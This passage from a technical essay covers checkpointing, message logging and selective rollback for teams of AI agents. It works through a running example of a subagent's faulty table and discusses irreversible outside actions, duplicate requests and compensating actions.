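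More elaborate rules try to force fewer saves, but they are easy to get wrong. *A Rollback in the History of Communication-Induced Checkpointing* (Garcia, Vieira and Buzato, 2017) proved that two published protocols that had seemed the most efficient of their kind could still produce checkpoints that belong to no consistent cut. Elnozahy and colleagues cite experiments in which processes made at least twice as many forced checkpoints as voluntary ones, and report that communication-induced checkpointing scales poorly as the number of processes grows.

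### Message logging

Message logging also records what each process received and in what order. Suppose B's machine crashes at 6:50 in the running example. B restarts from 6:00, and the log supplies C's table again, so C doesn't have to do anything.

Suppose instead that C's machine crashes at 6:50, after C has sent the table. C restarts from 6:00, receives its old inputs from the log and produces the same table again. C then has a record of sending the table that B holds, so B doesn't need to roll back. But this works only if C repeats its earlier work exactly, including the wrong conversion. An overseer who wants a different table therefore has to decide separately what to do about B.

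The method assumes piecewise determinism, which means that a process's execution can be divided into intervals that each begin with an event whose outcome the process can't predict, such as the arrival of a message. Between these events, the same starting state must always lead to the same result. The system must also identify every such event and log enough information to repeat it.

There are three ways to write the log:

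- **Pessimistic logging** puts each event in durable storage before it can affect any other process. The process has to wait for the write, but after a crash only the failed process goes back.
- **Optimistic logging** keeps recent entries in memory and writes them later. Normal work hardly slows down, but a crash can destroy entries that other processes' states depend on, and those processes must then go back too.
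- **Causal logging** attaches the entries that are not yet in durable storage to outgoing messages, so any process that depends on an event also holds the information needed to repeat it. Only the failed process goes back, and there is little waiting, but messages are larger and recovery is more complicated.

A language model doesn't meet the determinism assumption by itself. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a hosted model's output varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice, because rounding and the number of requests the server processes together affect the arithmetic. That system therefore treats each model call as an unpredictable event and records the output. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) does the same for tool results. During replay, it looks up each recorded model answer by a fingerprint of the entire request. A strict mode catches code that depends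 on something unrecorded, such as the current time.

Recorded outputs make the conversation repeatable, but they don't restore the sandbox. Elnozahy and colleagues distinguish between kinds of operating-system request in a way that also suits tool calls. If a tool only looked something up, the harness can return the recorded answer. If it changed a file or started a program, replay has to repeat the action unless a checkpoint already contains the change, and getting exactly the same effect can be difficult. Actions such as sending an email or making a payment should not be repeated, so they need separate treatment.

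The table summarises what each family requires, largely following Elnozahy and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Waiting during normal work | Storage | Who goes back after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated | Own saves only | Several checkpoints per process | Possibly everyone, as far as the start |
| Coordinated, blocking | Everyone waits for the slowest | One checkpoint per process | Everyone, to the last common checkpoint |
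| Coordinated, non-blocking | Own saves only | One checkpoint per process, plus messages in transit | Everyone, to the last common checkpoint |
| Communication-induced | Own saves and forced saves | Several checkpoints per process | Possibly several processes, by several checkpoints |
| Pessimistic logging | A write for each logged event | One checkpoint per process and a log | The failed process only |
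| Optimistic logging | Very little | Several checkpoints per process and a log | The failed process and any that depend on lost entries |
| Causal logging | Very little, but larger messages | One checkpoint per process and a log | The failed process only |

Elnozahy and colleagues preferred coordinated checkpoints to uncoordinated ones. On the machines of their time, writing the saved state to disk took far longer than exchanging coordination messages, so skipping those messages saved almost no time. They saw logging as useful mainly for programs that often interact with the outside world. Every commercial logging system they knew of used pessimistic logging because it made recovery simpler.

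All these methods assume the fail-stop model, in which a process either works correctly or stops (Treaster, *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems*). C doesn't fit this model because it made an error, kept running, and sent B a plausible table.

A consistent cut does not protect against this. All five agents' 7:00 checkpoints fit together, but B's and C's both contain results of the wrong conversion. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about snapshots containing a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Somebody still has to decide whether a restored state is fit to use and which agents the mistake has reached.

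### What is easier and harder with agents

Agents exchange far fewer messages than the processes of a large simulation, which may exchange data at every step. If all messages pass through one harness, the harness can store each message before delivering it. This method, called pessimistic logging, was unattractive for fast programs because it delays each message, but the delay is negligible compared with a model call that takes seconds.

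The log of model outputs is also a manageable size. The first Fermat run produced 6 billion output tokens, or roughly 24 gigabytes of uncompressed text at about four characters per token, not counting tool results.

Turn boundaries also help because they give each agent frequent chances to save. A harness that controls the message queues can save undelivered messages along with the agents. *Agent libOS* (2026), an experimental operating layer for agents, includes messages when it checkpoints an agent process and the processes below it.

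Shared files are a greater problem. Elnozahy and colleagues' model assumes that processes communicate only through messages, but agents often work in the same folder, code repository or database. If C had put its table in a shared folder and B had read it there, the harness's message log would not record the exchange, so a check of that log would wrongly accept C's saved state from 6:00 and B's from 7:00 as consistent.

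One remedy is to treat the folder as another participant, as *Safe to Resume?* does in its model, so that writing a file counts as sending the folder a message and reading a file counts as receiving one. The harness has to record which version of each file every agent read. Recording this is feasible when agents use a file-reading tool, but much harder when they run shell commands that open files without reporting it.

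An agent can also take so long to generate its changes that several others edit the same file between its read and its write. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models each operation on shared memory as a read, a period in which the agent generates its planned changes, and a write. It records the position in a common log at the read and at the write, so a checker can tell whether another agent changed the data in between. The model doesn't match any one deployed system.

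Long tool calls make blocking coordination less attractive. If one agent starts a forty-minute test suite just before a checkpoint, a blocking system makes every other agent wait up to forty minutes. With markers, the others save and continue while the busy agent's marker waits in its queue until the tests finish. The snapshot takes forty minutes to complete, and the other agents' harness has to keep copying any messages the busy agent sent before it saved.

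The harness could instead save the test program's memory partway through, if the sandbox supports that, or leave the test out of the checkpoint and rerun it after a restore. *Agent libOS* excludes active tasks from its checkpoints. When a test suite is left out, the only loss is the time needed to rerun it, provided the first run changes nothing that would affect the second.

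## Rolling back one subagent while the others keep their work

If an overseer sends C back to 6:00, any agent that has used something C produced after making its mistake has to go back too, or at least receive a correction. The other agents can stay where they are. Selective rollback therefore depends on finding the affected agents, and it saves the most work when there are few of them.

### Why replaying a log is not enough

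Message logging lets a crashed process restart alone only because the process sends the same messages again, but an overseer redirects C to get a different table. Suppose the harness restores C to 6:00, adds a note with the right conversion, and leaves B at 8:00. C then produces a correct table, but B's context still contains the old table and ninety minutes of work based on it. C's history will never contain the figures B used.

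Some of C's old inputs also stop being valid. The log still holds everything that other agents sent C after 6:10, and the harness can redeliver any message that didn't depend on what C did, such as a deadline from the orchestrator. It can't redeliver an answer to a question from C, because the redirected C may never ask that question. If C's question contained a wrongly converted figure, the agent that answered has also used C's faulty output.

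*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) separates seven properties that developers commonly call "replay". According to the paper, "deterministic replay" often means only that a run repeats once the model's outputs are fixed. Steering changes those outputs. *The Log is the Agent* acknowledges that a fork that changes a prompt has to re-execute the affected calls, although it doesn't have to rerun the history it shares with the original.

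### Finding the affected set

The affected set consists of the agents and files whose current state depends on the faulty agent's output after the fault. To find it, the harness needs a record of which agents wrote and read each message, shared file, database entry and task.

Let τ(X) be the contamination time of an agent or file X, the moment from which its state may depend on the fault. For the faulty agent, this is the time of the fault. The harness goes through the record once, in time order. Whenever Y receives, at time *r*, something that X produced at time *w* ≥ τ(X), the harness sets τ(Y) = *r*, unless Y already has an earlier contamination time. One pass is enough because nothing can receive an item before it exists. The affected set consists of every agent and file that has a contamination time at the end.

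The rule treats everything an agent does after reading a faulty message as suspect. This is cautious, but the message stays in the agent's context, so any later output may depend on it. Work is not suspect just because it happened later. A kept working until 8:00 without reading anything from C, so it stays out of the set.

Once the overseer knows there is a fault, selective rollback takes seven steps:

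1. Date the fault. If the exact moment is uncertain, use the earliest plausible one.
2. Trace who has read what since then. Hold back new messages between agents in the meantime, so that the set stops growing.
3. Work out the affected set and each member's contamination time.
4. Restore each member to its last checkpoint before that time, and keep the abandoned version for inspection.
5. Check whether the restored states and the untouched ones form a consistent cut.
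6. Replay the log for each restored agent from its checkpoint up to its contamination time, including the messages that unaffected agents sent it.
7. Give the faulty agent its correction and let the restored agents re-execute the rest.

Some harnesses already provide the fourth step for a single agent. *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, can rewind an agent to an earlier turn. It adds a boundary to the agent's log without deleting anything and restores changed files from an undo journal. It can also fork a new agent from any point in the log, with permissions no wider than the original's.

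The fifth step can reveal a message that B no longer has a record of sending. Suppose B sent A a message at 6:15, before it read C's table. Restoring B to 6:00 erases B's record of sending it, but A still has the message. A doesn't have to go back, because B's work between 6:00 and 6:30 was sound and doesn't need to change. When the harness replays B's recorded outputs for that half hour, as it would after a crash, B sends the same message again. Log replay is therefore still useful in steering, but only between a checkpoint and the contamination time. Without a complete log, A would have to go back too, and the rollback could spread from there, as in the domino effect.

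### The running example in agent-hours

In the running example, the faulty output reached three other agents.

| Agent | Contamination | Restored to | Agent-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6:10, its own mistake | 6:00 | 2 |
| B | 6:30, C's table | 6:00 | 2 |
| Orchestrator | 7:10, C's note | 7:00 | 1 |
| D | 7:30, the task based on the note | 7:00 | 1 |
| A | None | Stays at 8:00 | 0 |

The loss is 6 agent-hours. Restarting the whole run would lose 40, because five agents have each worked for eight hours, and returning all five to 6:00 would lose 10. The cut is consistent: the table, the note and D's new task are missing from the restored states of both sender and receiver. (B's email to the partner stays sent and needs separate treatment.)

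Selective rollback saves only 4 agent-hours here compared with returning everyone to 6:00, because the team is small and the mistake reached most of it. In a team of a thousand agents, returning everyone to 6:00 would lose 2,000 agent-hours, while selective rollback would still lose 6 if the mistake had spread no further. But if C had sent its table to everyone in the original team at 6:15, all five agents would have to return to 6:00 and selective rollback would save nothing.

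Of the lost time, 4 hours and 40 minutes is the total time between each agent's contamination and 8:00. The other 1 hour and 20 minutes is sound work that the agents did between their last hourly checkpoint and their contamination. If replay in the sixth step can reproduce that sound work completely, including its effects on files and programs, the loss falls to 4 hours and 40 minutes. Saving each agent just before it reads a message from another would reduce the loss by the same amount, but would require many more checkpoints.

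Even this figure is calculated as if everything an agent did after its contamination were worthless, but B may have spent part of that time on a chart unrelated to C's table. When someone changes the requirements during a run, *REVISE* (2026) checks whether the result of each workflow step is still valid, rather than judging each agent's work as a whole. It can therefore discard steps in the middle of a run and keep work from before and after them, provided it can prove this is safe.

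### A structured result instead of a free-text note

The orchestrator and D account for 2 of the 6 agent-hours, and neither opened C's table. The mistake reached them through a note. Suppose the note contained a report that the table was finished and a suggestion that someone search for cheaper suppliers, because costs looked twice as high as expected. The orchestrator acted on the suggestion and gave D the search.

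Suppose the harness had allowed C to return only a record with fixed fields: the task's status, the table's location and version, the number of rows, and any rows that C couldn't process. None of these depends on the conversion. The orchestrator would have recorded that the table was ready, and D would have continued with its original task. The affected set would have been B and C, and the loss would have been 4 agent-hours.

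A strict count of messages would still show a mismatch, because the orchestrator holds a record that C, rolled back to 6:00, has not yet sent. The harness can fix this by marking that version of the table as withdrawn and replacing the record when C finishes again. The orchestrator doesn't have to roll back, since none of its decisions used anything that the correction will change. This works only if the fields don't depend on the mistake. A field for the total cost, for example, would have passed on the error just as the note did.

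The restriction can block information the orchestrator needs. If costs really had doubled, the record had no field for reporting it.

### Deciding whether an agent can go back alone

There appears to be no published experiment that rolled back one agent in a working team and measured the effect on the others' work. Ding and colleagues report that research on keeping agents' state consistent is almost entirely about single agents, and they found no account of how rollback should work across several. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, lists systems that support "localized recovery" while preserving unaffected progress, including AgentGit, Shepherd and DART. The evidence for selective rollback comes from systems like these, each of which covers part of the procedure.

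*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when software may restore one subtask and leave the rest alone. Its example is a scheduling assistant whose first subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and whose second picks a time and sends invitations. If the first subtask turns out to have used an outdated calendar, the software can easily restore and retry it. But the invitations already sent may be for a time that the retry doesn't propose.

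DART works with agents whose steps follow an explicit diagram of permitted states and transitions. People review in advance which points in a subtask are safe to return to, what each subtask may read and write, and which of its effects the software may reverse. If *W*(*p*) is everything that subtask *p* may write and *R*(*q*) everything that subtask *q* may read, DART treats *q* as dependent on *p* whenever *W*(*p*) ∩ *R*(*q*) is not empty. After a failure, it goes through the following checks:

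1. It identifies exactly which subtask failed, including which occurrence if the same subtask ran more than once.
2. It considers only checkpoints of that subtask, at its start or at a reviewed point where a piece of work was complete.
3. It rejects a checkpoint if a finished subtask has already used the output that the rollback would erase.
4. It rejects a checkpoint if the rollback would cross an action that the reviewed policy treats as irreversible.
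5. It restores the latest checkpoint that remains. If none does, it blocks the local rollback and reruns the whole task.

Yang and colleagues prove that the third check is necessary. A recovery rule that rolls back *p* can't guarantee a correct result unless it also compensates for, invalidates or rolls back any finished *q* that used *p*'s output. The proof is short because it assumes that *q*'s state actually depends on the erased output. In the running example, selective rollback rolls back the agents that used C's output, and withdrawing the table record is a form of invalidation.

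Yang and colleagues tested DART with live models on three tasks (navigation, filling in schedules and diagnosis), injecting failures at chosen points. In the hardest cases, later work already depended on what the failed subtask had done. Returning to the start of that subtask failed in every such case. DART succeeded in all of them and repeated far less work than a full rerun. In the scheduling task, it repeated a median of 1 action in 1.1 seconds, compared with 29 actions in 34.7 seconds for a full rerun. In the ordinary cases, DART did about as well as returning to the start of the failed subtask.

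They also built a comparison system using LangGraph's own checkpoint functions. DART succeeded in the scheduling cases where later work depended on earlier work, but the LangGraph version failed. In the other three comparisons, both systems always succeeded and the LangGraph version was faster. The extra check therefore mattered in those scheduling cases but did little in the others.

Of 47 recovery decisions across five tasks, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, five because of dependent work and seven because of irreversible effects. None of the 35 was unsafe, and forcing any of the 12 would have been unsafe. But Yang and colleagues wrote the specifications that defined "safe", and no independent reviewer checked those specifications. The human review also takes time, and preparing the configuration for the scheduling task took 27 minutes in the one session they timed.

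DART would not have helped much in the running example. It reacts to visible failures such as timeouts and missing inputs, but C produced a plausible table without raising an error. Even if somebody had reported the fault, DART would not have rolled back C alone once B had finished work based on the table. It would have rerun everything, which takes 40 agent-hours. DART tests whether one subtask can be rolled back alone, but doesn't look for the smallest group that can be rolled back together. *AgentRewind* adds that DART is hard to apply to agents that choose their own steps, because it relies on an explicit diagram of steps.

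*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats a related problem for tool calls. In its example, an agent buying one laptop for a school compares two suppliers in separate branches. A checker lists every way the task can still finish without breaking the purchasing rules. It removes any that could rule out a result the school still requires, then returns those that remain or a proof that none do. An edit can fail this check even if every remaining step obeys the rules. For instance, the agent may not drop one branch if the school still requires both suppliers to be available. An overseer who abandons a subagent's branch can likewise discard a result that the task needs.

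Their analysis also supports holding messages back during the trace. A verdict applies only to the record the checker examined, and a step elsewhere in the run can make an acceptable restore unacceptable. Their system therefore checks again just before making the change, and switches to the new rules in a single step. In a live team, a trace finished at 8:00 could be wrong by 8:05 if agents were still exchanging messages.

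The core guarantees were proved in Lean, and the checker was tested on cases with 2 to 128 possible results. The checker requires every tool call to pass through a trusted program that records which calls refer to the same action. It doesn't check what the agents' contexts contain, so a restore could pass the check while B still had the wrong table.

### Keeping work that has other support

An agent may have reached a conclusion from a faulty source and a sound one together. If the sound source is enough, discarding the conclusion is wasteful. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a repair method around this point. It handles the stored memories of a single agent, and somebody has to tell it which memories are faulty. It then works in five stages:

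1. It builds a graph from the agent's records, linking memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers to whatever each one cites or comes from.
2. It follows the links forward from the faulty memories to everything that may depend on them. Coming later in time does not count as a link.
3. It keeps any conclusion that also cites at least one unaffected source.
4. It deletes the faulty memories, quarantines derived ones that still carry the faulty fact, and marks the unsupported steps as invalid.
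5. It re-executes only those invalid steps that the final answer needs, and gives the model the sound steps as fixed context.

The method produced a correct answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. The method also used 41.8% fewer model calls and kept every sound memory. In a second test with 50 cases, most with several faulty memories at once, it recovered 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method.

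A repair that produced the right answer once did not always hold. Wang and colleagues loaded the repaired memories into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. Of the cases their method had fixed in the first test, 26.6% failed again, compared with 12.1% for the model-judged repair. The table shows the results of removing parts of the method.

| Version | Correct answer | Failed again later | Model calls per case |
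|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.70 |
| Without the check for other support | 88.0% | 26.5% | 6.51 |
| Re-executing nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.01 |

The check for other support is lenient. A plan that sets a destination and a budget is kept if it cites one sound source, even if that source covers only the destination. But removing the check barely changed the rate of repeated failure. Re-executing nearly everything cut that rate to about a quarter but took four times as many model calls. An overseer who re-executes only what the current result needs should therefore expect some mistakes to return, and it would be sensible to ask again before relying on the repair.

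These figures come from one run per configuration, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers injected the faults themselves. The method also depends on complete and accurate records, because a missing link makes it keep contaminated work and a false link makes it discard sound work.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to several agents that share conclusions. In its example, a network problem leads an agent that manages cloud servers to wrongly record that a database has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and records a second conclusion, that all traffic should go elsewhere. If an engineer only restarts the database, the agent still has the false record and shuts the database down again.

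Their system keeps each conclusion, which they call a belief, as a separate record with links to the evidence and earlier beliefs behind it. If *J*\*(*b*) is everything that belief *b* rests on, directly or through other beliefs, the descendants of a false premise *p* are

Desc(*p*) = {*b* : *p* ∈ *J*\*(*b*)}.

A rollback deactivates *p* and all its descendants. If a descendant also has a direct source that is sound, a model tries to derive it again from its sound sources alone. If that succeeds, the result is added to the record as a replacement.

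He and Yu prove that every belief active after the rollback either has no link back to *p* or is a replacement derived without it. They also prove that every belief with no link to *p* survives. Both results hold because the first step deactivates everything linked to *p*, and only the repair step adds anything. The guarantee covers only recorded links, so if a model relied on *p* without recording it, the resulting belief stays active without contradicting the theorem.

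In a simulation with five agents managing 100 services, He and Yu injected false reports of crashes. When they restored only the servers, the agents made 6.4 further mistakes per incident, compared with 0.15 when they also removed the false premise. This is weak evidence, because they report a single recorded run and did not keep many of its settings. The baseline was also easy to beat, because agents that still hold the false record can be expected to repeat the mistake. A stronger test would compare removing only the premise with restoring the agents' whole contexts, which removes the premise but also discards sound conclusions.

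A harness can remove a single false belief only if it builds each prompt from separate records. In most current agents, the context is one long transcript, and the false belief has already shaped much of what follows it, so restoring an earlier checkpoint is more practical.

### Keeping the affected set small

Tracing is easier if fewer agents read each other's unfinished work. In the thousand-agent Fermat run that Martin describes, each agent worked on its own Git branch and shared a proof by submitting it to the main branch, where a grader checked it. A mistake on an agent's branch affects only that agent unless the grader accepts it and it is merged. All requests to the code repository and the shared database also passed through a gateway outside the sandboxes, and such a gateway is a good place to record which agent read what.

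The earlier Fermat run kept each statement and its proof in a separate file that the computer could check independently. This is close to an ideal hand-off because other proofs depend only on a lemma's statement, so an agent can replace the lemma's proof without affecting anything built on it. A false statement would still cause problems for everything that relies on it.

Most work doesn't divide that cleanly. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) describes the familiar case of one developer changing an interface while another writes code for the old version. Separate working copies don't prevent this conflict, and nobody may notice it until the two are combined. By then, each agent may have done hours of work based on its own version. Isolation limits how much work a problem affects, but it can also delay the problem's discovery.

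A shared memory can undo the benefit of separate workspaces. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested how one withdrawn fact spreads among three agents that share a store. The first agent carries out a task and records what it did, and a reviewer then looks up the relevant policy with its own query. In 352 of the 354 runs in which the study measured this spread, at least one later agent chose the unsafe action. The reviewer's query gave little protection because it retrieved the same bad information. The study concludes that a filter for withdrawn facts has to apply to every read. In the running example, marking C's table as withdrawn would help only if no agent could still retrieve the old version, or a note quoting it, by another route.

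Checkpoints before each delegation also help. *Checkpoints before each subagent call*, a feature request on the Cursor code editor's forum, proposes them so that users can return to the moment before a subagent "breaks everything". For several subagents launched together, it suggests either one checkpoint for the group or a separate record of each subagent's changes. Separate records are better for selective rollback, because restoring a group checkpoint rolls back the sound subagents along with the faulty one. In the running example, a checkpoint of D just before its new task at 7:30 would have saved half an hour of D's work.

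All of these measures restrict what agents learn from each other, which can make a team worse at its task. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that agents working independently found 21 flaws with about 6.5 million output tokens, while 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 with about 27 million. However, the communicating agents searched more widely, and about half of the flaws they found were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. In the area both groups covered, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so for this task communication mainly led the agents to different flaws.

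Missed messages can also cause failures that make an overseer want a rollback. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each acted for a different simulated user and shared something, such as a group food order. Blocking the order until the agents had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task.

For many teams, a better compromise is to let agents discuss plans and problems freely but record every exchange, and to keep results that other agents will build on in versioned files that someone has checked. A rollback may then affect more agents than it would under strict isolation, but the overseer can still work out which ones.

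## Actions that a rollback cannot undo

In the running example, at 7:15 B emailed a partner figures based on C's table. At 8:00 the overseer can restore every agent in the team, but the email stays in the partner's inbox. The inbox is part of the outside world, meaning everything a rollback cannot restore, such as sent messages, payments and other people's databases.

### The output commit problem

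Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Elnozahy and colleagues note that a printer cannot undo a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has paid out. They model the outside world as a process that exchanges messages with the system but can never roll back. The output commit problem is to ensure, before the system sends this process a message, that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails afterwards.

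The delay this causes depends on how the system saves its state. With coordinated checkpoints, every process must complete a new checkpoint before any of them can send a message to the outside world. Pessimistic logging lets the message leave at once, because the log already holds everything needed to recover the sender. The outside world may not repeat the messages it sends in, so the system usually stores each one before the program processes it.

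Suppose B's machine had crashed at 7:40. With a complete log, the harness would restore B from its 7:00 checkpoint and replay B's recorded inputs and outputs past 7:15 without resending the email. B would then have a record of the email the partner has, and the crash would have done no damage.

At 8:00, however, the overseer wants to return B to its state at 6:00, before it read C's table. The state from which B sent the email can be recovered from the log, but it contains the wrong figures. Applying the output commit rule to steering would require someone to be confident at 7:15 that nobody would later want to roll back past the email. Reliable storage can't justify that confidence, because whether anyone wants to roll back depends on whether B's work is correct.

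### Holding actions back

One remedy is to delay outside actions until someone has reviewed the work behind them. The harness holds B's email in an outbox while B carries on, then sends it after the review. Waiting only for a checkpoint would not help, because a checkpoint saves the state without checking whether the work is correct. If the harness sent the email as soon as the 8:00 checkpoint was complete, the partner would still receive wrong figures.

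The hold has to last at least until someone discovers the fault, which in this case takes 45 minutes. That delay is acceptable for one email, but holding ten actions that each need the result of the one before would add seven and a half hours to the run.

Holding therefore suits actions at the end of a piece of work, such as sending a report or publishing a release. It doesn't suit an agent that rents a server and needs to install software on it straight away. Holding also fails if the reviewer misses the mistake, which could happen with a table as plausible as C's. The hold can't reverse an action once the harness has released it.

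### Repeated requests and revived permissions

An agent restored to a point before an outside action may repeat that action. Many web services protect against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request has the same label, the service returns the first result instead of acting again, so a program that loses its connection during a payment can safely retry.

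This works for an ordinary program because it sends the same request with the same key. A restored agent may word the request differently or generate a new key, as with the bank transfer in *ACRFence*, so the service treats it as new. In an experiment with simulated services, all ten runs that restored a checkpoint repeated an action that had already succeeded, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The experiment was small and used one model, Qwen3-32B, but any agent that generates its own keys after the checkpoint could have the same problem.

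Rolling back can also restore a permission that the agent has already used. If a manager gives an agent a one-time approval, a checkpoint saved before the agent used it still records the approval as unused. In the same experiments, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected the second use, while a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again.

Both problems can arise by accident, but someone could also cause them deliberately, so *ACRFence* treats them as security weaknesses. *Safe to Resume?* demonstrated related weaknesses in Hermes, Cline and LangGraph without altering any checkpoint or breaking any restore function.

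*ACRFence* also surveyed twelve agent frameworks and found reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in all of them. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. Some of the reports describe tools that ran twice without any restore, so the survey doesn't measure how often rollback causes these problems. In one report, undoing one agent's work in Cursor also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

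The harness can prevent many duplicates by generating the keys itself and storing them where a rollback cannot change them. Services can also keep their own records of which approvals have been used. But a stable key does not undo the first action, and it can block a correction. If the restored B prepares an email with the right figures and the harness gives it the old email's key, the mail service may discard it as a duplicate, leaving the partner with the wrong figures.

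### A protected record of past effects

The harness can also keep a record of outside actions that rollbacks leave unchanged. *ACRFence* proposes a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, and the program responds in one of three ways:

- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the program returns the recorded result without acting again.
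- If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, it blocks the call, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit fork.
- If the call relies on a spent permission, it informs the agent before the agent attempts the call.

In the running example, because the figures have changed, the program should block B's new email and show the email from 7:15. The overseer could then have B send a correction that mentions the earlier message. But *ACRFence* describes a design that its developers had not yet built, and the model that compares the calls could misjudge them. For instance, a changed invoice number might be a corrected typo or a second invoice.

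An agent can also crash between taking an action and recording it. Suppose an agent requests a new access key from a cloud service. The service creates the key, but the agent crashes before recording it. The restored agent requests another, and the first key stays valid but untracked. If the agent instead records each action first, it may crash after recording a payment but before making it, and the restored agent will then skip the payment.

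*Safe to Resume?* tested both orders on 96 workflows with lasting outside effects. The researchers built two versions of each workflow, caused a failure between the action and the record, and resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted a recovery as failed if the agent repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that had not.

| Outside action | Workflows | Failed when acting first | Failed when recording first |
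|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These figures show that mistakes can happen whether an agent records an action before or after taking it, but the order determines which mistake is likely. For payments, recording first may be better, because a missed payment can be sent late, but a duplicate has to be recovered from the recipient. The figures do not measure how often agents fail in normal use, because every test had a failure at the worst possible moment.

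A better solution requires support from the service. Before paying an invoice, the harness records the planned payment and an idempotency key. It then sends the payment with that key and marks the entry as complete. If a crash leaves the entry open, the harness can check with the service whether the payment went through, or safely send it again with the same key. *Safe to Resume?* likewise recommends transactions, idempotency guarantees or durable records of effects. Email usually offers no such guarantee, but the sent folder may show whether a message went out.

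### Compensating actions

After an unwanted action has taken effect, the overseer can still take a compensating action to reverse it, such as issuing a refund or cancelling a booking. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed the idea in *Sagas* (1987) for long database transactions, which hold resources and make shorter transactions wait. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. Either all of the short transactions finish, or the database runs compensating transactions to amend what has been done.

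If *T*₁ to *T*ⱼ have finished and the saga cannot continue, the database runs their compensations in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel but cannot find a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one.

Other people can see and use the result of each step as soon as it finishes, so compensation doesn't always restore the original situation. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, or a flight may have sold out in the meantime. A compensating action can also fail or run twice, so it needs an idempotency key and an entry in the protected record, like any other outside action.

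The natural compensation for B's email is a second email with the correct figures, but it may come too late if the partner has already placed an order based on the first. The order then depends on C's mistake, just as the work of the agents in the affected set does, but the overseer cannot reverse it. After returning to 6:00, B has no record of the first email, so the overseer has to tell it what the partner received or send the correction without B.

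*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as restoring an earlier checkpoint and running compensating actions, where such actions exist, for effects that have already taken place. It describes six ways to intervene in an agent's work and ranks rollback as the one that demands the most from the surrounding software.

Common tests of agents give developers little reason to build this software. Ding and colleagues note that AppWorld and τ-bench, two benchmarks in which agents change stored data, check whether an action was correct but not whether the agent or its harness can trace and undo a wrong one.

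### Planarian: undoing changes to an outside database

Planarian, a system from Guo and colleagues, has compensation built into its checkpoints, called statepoints. Each statepoint saves a sandbox together with a position in the log of service calls. Planarian returns to that position by undoing the later calls, so it doesn't need a copy of the outside service.

All calls to the service go through a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the service. The prototype handles databases that use SQL, the standard language for reading and changing tables. When the agent requests a change, the proxy takes four steps:

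1. It checks whether it can make the request reversible. If it can't, it refuses the request.
2. It adds a statement that saves the original rows before the change, and another that records which rows the change affected.
3. It sends all three statements as one transaction, so the database carries out either all of them or none.
4. After the transaction succeeds, it adds the compensating action to an undo log.

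The third step avoids part of the problem in the 96-workflow test. A database change and the data needed to reverse it become permanent together, so a crash can't leave the change without that data.

To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox and runs the compensating actions in reverse order. It then restores the files and finally the running programs. For example, if an agent deleted 40 customer records and then added a summary, Planarian would remove the summary and then put the 40 records back.

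Planarian rolls back the agent's files but not its context. It adds a notice that a rollback has happened, a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. This helps an agent that is trying out alternatives. It is less suitable for C, whose context would still contain the wrong conversion, so the overseer would have to restore C's context separately.

Guo and colleagues measured Planarian's overhead by recording agents' actions and replaying them with and without it. On two sets of tasks, they compared Planarian with a simpler system that makes a full copy at each checkpoint.

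| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks that change an outside database | 3% | Not compared |

In the database test, Planarian saved a statepoint after every request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. The extra SQL statements made each database call take about 1.3 times as long but added less than 0.3% to the total time.

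The low overhead applies only to actions that Planarian can reverse. Its proxy would have refused B's email, which would have protected the partner from the wrong figures but also prevented B from doing that part of its task. An operator could let B bypass the proxy when sending email, but a rollback could not then unsend it. Services other than SQL databases need their own rules for making requests reversible.

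Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. A team with a shared database can easily break this assumption. Suppose C changes a price at 6:40 and A changes it again at 7:20. If Planarian undoes C's change by restoring the old row, it also erases A's update. Selective rollback would need to detect such conflicts and merge the changes.

Similarly, a forked sandbox can't use the proxy unless the database supports separate branches, as Dolt and Neon do. Otherwise the two continuations would write to the same database and interfere with each other.

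### Reusing an earlier approval

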